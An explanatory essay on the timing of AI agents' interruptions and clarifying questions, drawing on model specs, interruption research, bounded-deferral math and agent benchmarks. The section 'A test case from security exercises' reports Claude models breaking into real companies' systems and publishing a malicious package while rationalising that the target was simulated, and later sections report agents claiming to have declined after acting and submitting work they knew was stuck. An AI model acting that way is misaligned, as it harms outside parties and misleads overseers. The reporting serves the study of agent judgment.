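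OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and grouped its guidance under five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. Timing is not one of the five values, but not disturbing someone during a presentation would fit under acting with care.

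In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but several of the changes he describes concern timing. For example, the model should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, such as a user writing an angry email they may later regret. The model can raise this "when appropriate", but it must not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make. The model therefore has to choose when to speak, and in this case it has only the short time between the user writing the email and the email going out.

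OpenAI also moved the section on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets this change. It fits the weaker version of the second premise, that people want to choose where they have a say, but it also lets a user remove a safeguard with a hasty "just do it".

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, but the two companies seem closer on timing. Both want the model to pause before serious and irreversible steps, avoid trivial questions, and accept a human order to stop. The clearest difference is OpenAI's 2025 shutdown timer, which depended on the clock rather than the model's judgment.

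### A test case from security exercises

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models fell well short of that. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no person taking part.

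In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that outside machines then installed. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated for most of the run, but the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Its failure to stop could have been an error of belief, values or timing.

Anthropic's first report, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

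Two experiments led to a change in this view. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs after 1 percent of its actions. An inability to recognize individual clues therefore doesn't explain the failure.

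The researchers also edited what the model had just seen at certain points in the record and restarted it from there. When they added stronger evidence that the system was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. If a mistaken belief had been driving the behavior, correcting the belief should have changed the behavior.

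Mythos 5 would still stop to avoid harm, but only when it was close to certain that the harm was real. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued the upload by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

The threshold analysis from the previous section shows why that is a fault. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 and damaging a real company's systems is worth −100. When asked partway through, the model gave a 5 percent probability that its target was real. Continuing is then worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, compared with 0 for stopping, so the model should have stopped even if its stated belief was sincere. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent without any new evidence. At 1 percent, continuing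 roughly breaks even.

The model also justified continuing on the grounds that its next step was not yet the harmful one and that it would abort if it later met signs of a real identity check. Putting off the decision might be sensible for an agent that will judge just as well later, but Mythos 5 became less likely to stop and think as it went on. Shortly after it committed to its plan, around action 70, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 percent of its answers to follow-up questions. By action 250 it did so in about 15 percent, and the package did not go out until about action 1,400.

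A reminder of the exercise's limits also became less effective within a few turns. When the reminder was the last thing in the record, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of runs. That fell to 55 percent after one further turn of the model's own activity, 45 percent after two and 40 percent after three, although the wording was the same each time. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. Some of the effect may come from the record itself, which already contained harmful actions for the model to continue.

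Anthropic names two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Of the three possible explanations, values seem the most important, since the model gave too little weight to harming outsiders and then interpreted the evidence so that it could continue. Timing explains how the failure developed and when a correction would have worked best. The case only weakly supports the third premise, because breaking into a stranger's systems would have been wrong at any time.

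An incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 is closer to a failure to ask. The model correctly recognized its target as a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, and it almost never questioned that assumption. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Asking about authorization would have been valuable, but there was no one in the run to answer. In another incident, an internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real. That may have been luck, since it continued in most of the runs that Anthropic restarted.

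OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models should treat side effects as real even when a task shows signs of being a simulation. An agent following this rule would not have to decide whether the task is a simulation before it stops. But the rule makes an exception for explicit instructions to the contrary, and an agent determined to continue could argue that being told it had no internet access was such an instruction.

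### How neglected the subject is

Researchers in other fields have studied timing for decades. Horvitz's LookOut was already delaying its offers of help in 1999, and researchers in human–computer interaction have since run many experiments on when to interrupt people. Decision theorists could calculate the value of waiting for information even before that.

Gulati and colleagues reviewed the existing benchmarks for language-model agents in May 2026 and found that they treated asking as something an agent either can or can't do. Tests on one of them, a set of 285 underspecified tasks called LHAW, had found agents asking at inappropriate points, but had not varied the timing to measure its effect. Methods that ask whenever confidence falls below a threshold also ignore timing, since they assume that an answer is equally useful at any point in the task. Gulati and colleagues say they are the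 first to measure how a clarification's value changes over a long task.

Anthropic's reminder test is also a controlled timing experiment, although the company ran it to explain an accident. In both studies, researchers varied when the agent received information and recorded what it did next. Neither study measured how much the timing burdens a person, because a script supplied the clarifications and researchers delivered the reminders by editing a record.

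## When a person can be interrupted

Researchers in human–computer interaction have measured how badly timed messages affect people, mostly students and office workers at desktop computers. Before an agent interrupts someone, it has to estimate how much harm the message will do now and how soon the person is likely to be free. The research helps with both estimates.

### What an interruption costs

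The same message can do more or less harm depending on when it arrives. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) first asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began, a boundary psychologists call a breakpoint. The researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be breakpoints most viewers agreed on, such as just after someone corrects a spelling mistake, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while the person is still typing the correction.

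Sixteen students then edited documents, summarized video clips and searched for academic citations. During most of the tasks, a full-screen pop-up showed the opening of a news story, and the student had to pick a title for it. The students rated their annoyance 56 percent higher and their frustration 49 percent higher when the pop-up came at a predicted worst moment than at a predicted best one. They also rated the software as 43 percent more respectful of their work when the pop-up came at the predicted best moments.

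Timing had no significant effect on how long the students took to finish or how quickly they went back to work. The benefit also looks smaller when the best moments are compared with random ones, which is a fairer comparison because ordinary software interrupts at arbitrary moments rather than deliberately bad ones. In that comparison, the only statistically significant difference was in the students' sense of time pressure. In the video task, the badly timed pop-up covered the clip the student was trying to watch, so some of the annoyance may have come from missing the clip.

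Other experiments had conflicting results on speed. In a study by Bailey and Konstan (2006), people interrupted in the middle of a task took up to 27 percent longer and made up to twice as many errors, according to a summary in *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010). *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people worked faster when interrupted. Its 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a personnel manager who had to answer 12 emails in each of three rounds. In two rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. Some questions were about personnel, and others were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a company party.

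Participants spent 20.3 to 20.6 minutes on the emails in the interrupted rounds and 22.8 minutes in the uninterrupted round, and made no more errors when interrupted. These times exclude the interruptions, so the interrupted rounds may not have ended any sooner. Average stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration and effort rose too. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose, and become more stressed as a result. Questions on the same subject as the emails were as disruptive as unrelated ones, so an agent's question about the user's own project may disrupt the user as much as an unrelated question would.

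*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, reports the reverse pattern, with longer task times and no effect on stress. Because the findings disagree, judging an agent's interruptions by a single measure is risky. A developer who checked only whether users finished on time could miss the harm that Mark and colleagues found, and one who asked only about stress could miss the lost time.

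### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguished four methods for deciding when software should interrupt. He imagined a person who supervises a robotic driver while talking to a passenger:

- **Immediate:** the robot breaks in as soon as it needs something and insists on an answer.
- **Negotiated:** the robot signals that it needs attention, and the person chooses when to respond.
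- **Mediated:** the robot sends its request to another program, which decides when and how to pass it on.
- **Scheduled:** the robot may interrupt only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

He compared the methods in an experiment with 36 people. They played a video game in which they had to catch characters jumping from a building. During each four-and-a-half-minute trial, 80 small puzzles about matching shapes or colors also arrived. When a puzzle appeared, it hid the game, but the game kept running.

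Players caught the most jumpers when they could negotiate interruptions, but they put off the puzzles and left more of them undone. With immediate interruptions, they solved the puzzles promptly but made more mistakes and caught fewer jumpers. The scheduled version, which released puzzles every 25 seconds, caused the fewest switches between tasks, but players caught the fewest jumpers. The mediated version held puzzles back until there were few jumpers on the screen, and its results were middling on every measure.

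No method was best overall, so the choice depends on which failure matters more. An agent that has just noticed it is sending customer data to the wrong address should interrupt immediately, because a late answer would be worse than a disruption. A question about the color of a chart can wait until the user chooses to take it. Mediation's middling result may be due more to McFarlane's mediator, which only counted jumpers, than to mediation in general.

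### Waiting for a break in the task

Iqbal and Bailey's Oasis is a more sophisticated mediator that delivers notifications at breakpoints. To notify the user, a program sends Oasis a request specifying what size of breakpoint to wait for and the longest acceptable delay. For a programmer, switching from editing code to compiling it is a fine breakpoint, moving to another source file is a medium one, and leaving the work to play some music is a coarse one. Oasis looks for breakpoints in the last 30 seconds of mouse, keyboard and window activity. If the right kind doesn't come in time, Oasis delivers the notification anyway.

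Iqbal and Bailey tested Oasis with 16 students, who each spent about two hours on an open-ended programming or diagram-drawing task and received 16 notifications. Oasis delivered some immediately and held others until the next breakpoint it detected. Holding a notification delayed it by about 90 seconds on average, but reduced frustration by 20 percent and reaction time by 25 percent. The students wanted notifications about their task at one of the smaller breakpoints, while they were still thinking about it, and general announcements only after they had left the task.

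These benefits appeared even though Oasis was not very good at finding breakpoints. In an earlier trial, it agreed with users on the location of only 40 to 43 percent of them and often got the size wrong. In the main experiment, it looked for breakpoints of any size and found 59 percent of them in programming and 52 percent in diagram drawing. A missed breakpoint only delays a notification until the next one, which may explain why the system still helped. These percentages don't count false alarms, which would be worse because they would put a notification in the middle of a step.

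### Predicting whether someone is busy

Oasis looks for good moments to interrupt but doesn't estimate how interruptible the person is between them. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a program that makes this estimate by learning when a particular user is busy. During training, BusyBody occasionally plays a harp sound and shows two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". In the background it records typing, switches between windows, calendar appointments, the computer's location and whether the microphone picks up conversation. BusyBody uses the answers to train a Bayesian network, a model of how each observation changes the probability that the user is busy.

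BusyBody then calculates an expected cost of interruption. If *E* is the evidence, *I*ᵢ a possible state of the user and *C*(*I*ᵢ) the cost of interrupting in that state, the formula is

ECI = Σᵢ *p*(*I*ᵢ | *E*) *C*(*I*ᵢ).

Users can set *C* by stating how much they would pay to avoid an interruption. One participant would pay $1 when busy and nothing when free, so a 70 percent chance of being busy would give an expected cost of 70 cents.

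Four Microsoft employees used BusyBody for several weeks. It correctly predicted 87, 70, 85 and 71 percent of their answers held out from training, and it did best for the two people who had supplied the most answers. It's hard to tell how good these results are, because the paper doesn't report how often each person was busy. If someone is busy 80 percent of the time, a program that always guesses "busy" will be right 80 percent of the time. The training prompts also interrupted the participants, who found them somewhat annoying.

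*Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, 2005) compares a statistical model with human observers at judging when someone can be interrupted. The researchers recorded 602 hours of audio and video in the offices of four university administrators, who rated their own interruptibility on a five-point scale about twice an hour. The administrators chose the least interruptible level in 32 percent of the 672 ratings, so always guessing that they were at some other level would be right 68 percent of the time. The model was right 82.4 percent of the time. Forty strangers who watched the recordings and judged whether they would interrupt were right 76.9 percent of the time, so the model did at least as well as they did.

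The model had an advantage that a working system would lack, because its input came from students who watched the recordings and noted who was sitting, talking or using the phone. The administrators also had similar jobs and almost always kept their doors open. They didn't respond to 54 of the prompts, which the researchers counted as the least interruptible level. These made up a quarter of all the cases at that level, but Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues (2003) found in an earlier analysis of the same recordings that leaving them out hardly changed the accuracy.

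The earlier analysis also found that much of the predictive power came from knowing whether anyone in the room was talking. This suggests that a microphone could supply much of the useful information that a camera and a roomful of sensors would. Its models were about 78 percent accurate overall. Another version, tuned to avoid unwanted interruptions, did so in 90 percent of its predictions and was still 75 percent accurate overall.

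### Bounded deferral

An agent that knows a user is probably busy still has to decide how long to hold a message. Under bounded deferral, it holds the message until the user is free or a time limit expires, whichever comes first. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achloptas and Horvitz, 2005) shows how to choose the limit.

Let *f*(*t*) be the loss if the user sees the message after a delay of *t*, and let *c* be the cost of interrupting a busy user. Interrupting a free user costs nothing. Suppose that a busy user becomes free at a constant rate *λ*, so that the probability of still being busy after time *t* is e^(−*λt*). If the agent sets its limit at *t*, the expected cost is

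*W*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*) [*c* + *f*(*t*)] + ∫₀ᵗ *λ*e^(−*λs*) *f*(*s*) d*s*.

The first term covers the case in which the user is still busy at the limit, so that the agent causes both an interruption and the full delay. The integral covers the cases in which the user becomes free at some earlier time *s* and only the delay matters. When we differentiate, the terms containing *f*(*t*) cancel, leaving

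*W*′(*t*) = e^(−*λt*) [*f*′(*t*) − *λc*].

The exponential is always positive, so only the comparison between *f*′(*t*) and *λc* matters. *f*′(*t*) is how fast the message is losing value. *λc* is the expected benefit per minute of waiting, which is the chance per minute that the user becomes free multiplied by the disruption this would avoid. If *f*′(*t*) is always below *λc*, the agent should wait until the user is free, however long that takes. If it is always above, the agent should interrupt at once.

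A limit in between makes sense only if the message starts to lose value faster. At a point where *f*′(*t*) = *λc*, the second derivative of the cost is *W*″(*t*) = e^(−*λt*) *f*″(*t*), which must be positive for a minimum. (Achloptas and Horvitz print this condition with the sign reversed in their general analysis, but give it correctly for the exponential case.) If the loss starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, *f*′(*t*) crosses *λc* twice, first at a local minimum and then at a local maximum. The agent has to compare the cost of interrupting at the first crossing with the cost of waiting until the user is free, since a message that has already lost most of its value may no longer justify an interruption.

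Field data from Microsoft gives a value for *λ*. A telephone system there let employees define when they were busy, based on the program they were using and whether they were talking. Over three working days, 113 users had 4,803 busy periods lasting 43.12 seconds on average, so *λ* is 60/43.12, or about 1.39 per minute. If an interruption costs $1, then *λc* is $1.39 per minute. A message should therefore wait until the user is free if each minute of delay costs the same amount and that amount is less than $1.39.

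At 50 cents per minute, for example, waiting loses 36 cents on average, while interrupting costs $1. At $2 per minute, waiting loses $1.44, so the agent should interrupt immediately. Suppose instead that the agent has a question about a meeting that starts in three minutes. Waiting loses 20 cents per minute until the meeting starts and $3 per minute afterwards. The best limit on waiting is three minutes. The chance that the user will still be busy by then is only 1.5 percent, and the expected cost is about 16 cents.

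The data don't quite fit the exponential assumption, because an exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, and the standard deviation here was larger, at 51.79 seconds. This suggests that some busy periods last much longer than the average would imply, and a message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in one of the long ones. Such a message waits an average of (mean² + standard deviation²)/(2 × mean), or about 53 seconds. The break-even loss therefore falls from $1.39 to about $1.14 per minute if the agent can only interrupt now or wait until the user is free.

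A user who has been busy for several minutes may also be less likely to become free in the next minute. If *λ* falls to a third of its original value, *λc* falls to 46 cents, and the message losing 50 cents per minute becomes worth an interruption. So a time limit can make sense even for a message that loses value steadily, but only if *λ* changes over time.

*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) estimates what bounded deferral would have done for two people's email over a working week. With alerts held for at most four minutes, the number arriving during busy periods would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. The estimate comes from logs, without any real alerts being delayed, so it doesn't show whether the two people would have felt less disturbed. It also depends on how "busy" is defined. If an employee's rules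 counted programming as busy and web browsing as free, a ten-second look at a web page would have ended the busy period, even if the employee was still thinking about the code.

### Agents with hours of work to do

The comparison between *f*′(*t*) and *λc* applies to an agent's question as well as to an email alert, but the quantities are different. A 90-second delay hardly matters in a five-hour task if the agent has other work to do in the meantime. *f*′(*t*) stays close to zero while the agent has work that doesn't depend on the answer and jumps when that work runs out, so that moment is a natural time limit for the question.

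The 43-second average, on the other hand, is a poor guide to a user who is asleep or in a long meeting. In the quarterly-report example, the user was on a call until eleven. If the agent knows this from the calendar, it doesn't need *λ* and can compare the loss from the whole delay with *c*. Suppose it is 10:20 and an interruption costs $1. If the delay costs 2 cents per minute, waiting 40 minutes loses 80 cents and the agent should wait. At 3 cents per minute, waiting loses $1.20 and the agent should interrupt the call.

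An agent's question can also demand more of the user than the notifications in these experiments did. The students who saw Adamczyk and Bailey's pop-up needed only the paragraph in front of them, whereas someone whose agent asks a question in its third hour of work may have to remember what the task was. This extra effort isn't necessarily a reason to wait. If answering would take the user five minutes at any time, waiting doesn't save those minutes, so *c* should include only the extra harm of asking while the user is busy. But that harm may be larger for a complicated question, because answering it can make the user lose track of their own work.

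An agent also needs a way to find out whether the user is busy. BusyBody could see window titles and listen for conversation because it ran on the user's computer. An agent running on a company's servers may not have access to this information, and many users wouldn't want to give it access. Oasis's division of labor could help. The agent would send its question and a time limit to a program on the user's computer, which would choose when to ask without telling the agent what the user was doing. The program could also queue questions from several agents.

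Sending fewer messages isn't always an improvement. In *Notifications and Awareness* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2010), 20 Microsoft employees turned off their email alerts for a week. Twelve opened their email program an average of 41 percent less often, but the other eight opened it more than twice as often. Of the 18 who answered a survey afterwards, 17 wanted their alerts back. People whose agent works silently for hours may likewise interrupt themselves to check on it. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design framework for agents whose users are mostly busy with something else, therefore covers both the agent's requests and the user's own visits, and links them to the same view of the task.

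Much of the recent work on agents extends the older research through design and theory. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), for instance, builds on Horvitz's analysis to explain when agents should take the initiative, and cites the finding about breakpoints. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) covers the design of short periods when a person is waiting for an agent.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of user attention for a whole task and evaluates how they use it. The comparisons hold either the number of interruptions or their total burden equal, and people judge how burdensome the interruptions are. The two measures differ because one question that takes ten minutes to answer can be a greater burden than three that take a few seconds each. A budget makes an agent choose which questions to ask, while bounded deferral determines when to ask a question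 the agent has already chosen. A developer could combine the two by deducting more from the budget when a question interrupts a busy user.

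## When to ask for clarification

An agent can ask at the right time only if it notices that it lacks information. Researchers test this by giving agents tasks that deliberately omit facts and a tool for questioning a simulated user, usually another language model that has been given those facts. Agents in early 2026 often guessed instead of asking, but several current models do far better. Gulati and colleagues also controlled when the answer arrived. Late answers often helped less, but the paper's tables don't support the precise deadlines in its summary.

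### Removing facts from a task

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns complete tasks into underspecified ones. The tasks come from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where an agent answers requests by choosing among many real software tools; TheAgentCompany, where it does office work at a simulated software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, where it repairs real open-source programs. A language model lists the separate facts in each task's instructions and labels each one as part of the goal (what to produce), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or context.

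The model also rates how badly the task would go wrong without the fact (its criticality) and how easily an agent could work the fact out (its guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. A fact's priority for removal is

criticality × (1 − guessability).

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent fails without it and can't guess it. An equally critical input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5.

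These ratings are only predictions, so Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the altered tasks. They called a gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the results varied, and benign if every run reached the same successful result. They discarded gaps that had just created a different task. For example, removing the ages from a request for users aged 18 to 34 turns it into a valid request for all users. They kept 285 altered tasks.

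Agents solved far fewer tasks because of the gaps, and asking recovered only part of the loss. Averaged over the models tested, agents solved 96 percent of the original MCP-Atlas tasks, 44 percent of the altered ones, and 73 percent of the altered ones when they could ask. On TheAgentCompany the figures were 66, 30 and 37 percent, and on SWE-Bench Pro they were 91, 73 and 79 percent. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded.

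The models differed widely in how often they asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs and raised its score from 69 to 91 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But many of GPT-5.2's questions helped it little. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched its 32-point improvement with fewer than half as many questions.

Agents handled vague wording worse than missing facts. When the researchers replaced facts in TheAgentCompany tasks with vague phrases such as "the file", 173 of the altered tasks were outcome-critical, compared with 146 when they deleted the facts. They suggest that agents guess confidently when the wording is vague because the gap is harder to notice.

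The models also adapted to what they were told about the user. Over 300 MCP-Atlas runs, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user ready to answer, and 124 when they described a busy executive. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the first user and 16.7 with the second. So an agent that knows a user is busy may ask less, but some of the questions it drops would have been useful.

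A language model that reviewed the runs flagged timing errors in at most 4 percent of those with questions. Timing may be a bigger problem than this figure indicates, because the researchers counted an agent that starts critical work before asking under "under-clarification", a category that covered 21 to 31 percent of the same runs.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

An attentive agent could spot many of those gaps by reading the instructions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tests agents on gaps that are harder to see at the start. Human annotators altered 300 tasks, half programming and half database queries, so that each contained three to five "blockers". A blocker is a piece of information that the agent needs to finish the task but that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One query, for example, is about "quick pit stops" in motor racing,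 with no definition of "quick". The agent can be sure the definition is missing only after searching the database and the accompanying notes.

To check this, the researchers took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for exploring the database. It then asked about only 11 percent of the blockers, compared with 61 percent when it could explore. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues also made sure searching could not reveal the missing facts, so their tasks don't test the choice between searching and asking that *When Should AI Agents Ask?* analyzes.

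The simulated user supplies a fact if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Precision (*P*) is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall (*R*) is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. The main score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Asking too many questions and asking too few both lower an agent's Ask-F1 score. Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that resolves four of them with 50 questions has 80 percent recall and 8 percent precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent. An agent that resolves one blocker with a single question and guesses the rest has 20 percent recall and 100 percent precision, for an Ask-F1 of 33 percent.

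Ask-F1 doesn't account for timing, though, so a question counts the same whether the agent asks it before or after writing the wrong query. Every task also contains blockers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can avoid asking when no information is missing.

The results for database queries were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Solved with complete information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
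|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |

No model solved more than 9.4 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information, although all of them solved at least 67 percent with complete information. Trinh and colleagues think programming tasks lead agents to rely on common engineering habits, which may be wrong for the task at hand.

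The fall from 90.7 to 39.3 percent makes Opus 4.6's judgment look worse than its recall does, because an agent passes only if it resolves every blocker. If it has a 0.6 probability of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in 0.6⁴ = 13 percent of runs. Its chance of resolving all four at least once in three independent runs is 34 percent, close to the actual 39.3 percent.

Agents don't always ask when they notice a gap in what they know. In 45 percent of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models mostly failed at an earlier stage, by working confidently from a wrong belief.

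Newer models score much higher. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3 and GPT-5.4 9.7. These appear to be percentages of tasks solved in at least one of three runs, since the scores for the two oldest GPT models nearly match the averages in the original study. However, Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the leaderboard and averaged 24 in the study, so the test conditions may have changed for some models. That makes small differences hard to interpret, but it can't explain a rise from about 10 to almost 80.

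The best current models therefore seem to find most of the gaps in these tasks. They may still be asking too many questions, but the share of tasks solved wouldn't reveal this because needless questions don't lower it.

### Telling when to hold back

A fair test of judgment also needs tasks that the agent should carry out. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one respect, which may be the request, the data or the available tools. The agent should do one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, for instance because a detail is missing, two records conflict or a tool has failed.

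An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that ignores the content and acts at random with probability *q* gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25 percent.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 percent. On average, the models were right in 80.6 percent of the cases where they should act and 59.1 percent of those where they should hold back. Although the top two models had similar totals, Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0 percent) than at acting (76.5 percent), while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5 percent at acting and 65.4 percent at holding back.

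Some agents recognized the problem too late. In a travel task, seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those where the agent should have held back, the agent took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have declined. When the warning sign appeared during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had received it from a tool.

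The models also refused or asked about as often when the task involved an action, such as sending an email (63 percent of cases), as when it involved only a report (62 percent). An agent that weighed the consequences should have refused or asked more often before acting, because a mistaken bank transfer is usually harder to correct than a mistaken report.

Liu and colleagues conclude that making models better at tasks won't by itself teach them when to stop. In 15 of the 17 models, success on one half of a pair went with slightly less success on the other, although the link was statistically significant in only six. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so the results don't show whether the models that now lead on HiL-Bench would also do well on these pairs. A model that had simply learned to ask more often could score higher on HiL-Bench but lower on the tasks where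 it should act.

### When the first reply doesn't settle it

Users often give unhelpful replies to clarifying questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten chat models on 6,120 short conversations that begin with an ambiguous request. The simulated user either refuses to clarify or gives a reply that is precise, vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong. At each turn, the model has to decide whether to ask or answer. It should generally answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after the other kinds of reply.

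Luo and colleagues report that models ask too little and that this gets worse as a conversation goes on. The ten models averaged 77 percent accuracy on the first turn, 54 percent on the second and 49 percent on the third. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87 to 51 to 21 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to 64 percent and then recovered to 80. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 also recovered on the third turn.

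The second turn is a poor measure of under-asking because it includes users who have already answered precisely or refused. A model that keeps questioning them is asking too much. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice with only 14.5 percent of users who refused. Only conversations with unhelpful replies continue to a third turn, where the right choice is generally to ask again. All ten models were less accurate there than on the first turn, which still supports the finding that models ask too little. But the finding covers only three turns of chat, so it is weak evidence of how an agent behaves hours into a task.

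A user may also be unable to answer because they haven't decided what they want. *When to Act, When to Wait* (Qian, Huang et al., 2025) simulated this with two language models. One played a user whose needs became clearer during the conversation, and the other played an assistant that saw only what the user said. In some scenarios, conversations with moderate uncertainty (40 to 60 percent) went better than those with complete transparency. This suggests a possible disadvantage of asking early, although the simulation doesn't establish how real users behave. A manager who hasn't thought about who will read a report can't say how technical it should be, and may give a better answer after seeing an outline.

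An agent can word a question well and still ask it at the wrong time. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) considers dialogues in which a system has to work out which object a person means. A clear question can still be useless if it is about a feature that doesn't distinguish the remaining candidates. The system therefore writes both a question and an answer, and a separate component chooses between them.

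### Supplying the answer at fixed points

None of these tests isolates the effect of delay, because an agent that asks late may also be less capable or ask a worse question. Gulati and colleagues avoided this problem by preventing the agent from asking and sending it the missing fact at a point they chose, in an ordinary user message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

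The experiment used 84 of the altered tasks from LHAW: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three sets, and DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on MCP-Atlas, which makes 288 combinations of a task and a model. Each combination had three runs under each of seven conditions: complete instructions, no answer, and an answer at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the trajectory. The total was 6,048 runs.

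The answer at fraction *t* came after action *Bt*, rounded down, where *B* is the average number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. If *Bt* rounded down to zero, the answer came after the first action. For a task with a *B* of 10, the five answers came after actions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

This rounding matters on MCP-Atlas, where tasks needed only 6 to 20 actions. The answer at "10 percent" came after the first action in every task shorter than 20 actions, and in a six-action task, so did the answer at 30 percent.

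Gulati and colleagues measured success with pass@3, the probability that at least one of three runs succeeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability *s*, then

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − *s*)³.

Pass@3 is a generous measure because a user normally gets one run. An agent that succeeds in 40 percent of single runs has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.6³ = 0.78. With exactly three runs per condition, each combination of task and model scores either 1 or 0, and the published figures are averages of those scores.

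### Commitment and the value of a late answer

The study's predictions rest on commitment, the share of actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Gulati and colleagues propose that it limits the value of information, here the improvement in success that the answer brings:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

VOI(0) is the value of an answer at the start, VOI(*t*) is its value at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the commitment at that time. In the quarterly report, *C* was 0.8 after 30 actions. If knowing the right calendar at the start would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points, an answer after action 30 could raise it by at most 40 × (1 − 0.8) = 8 points.

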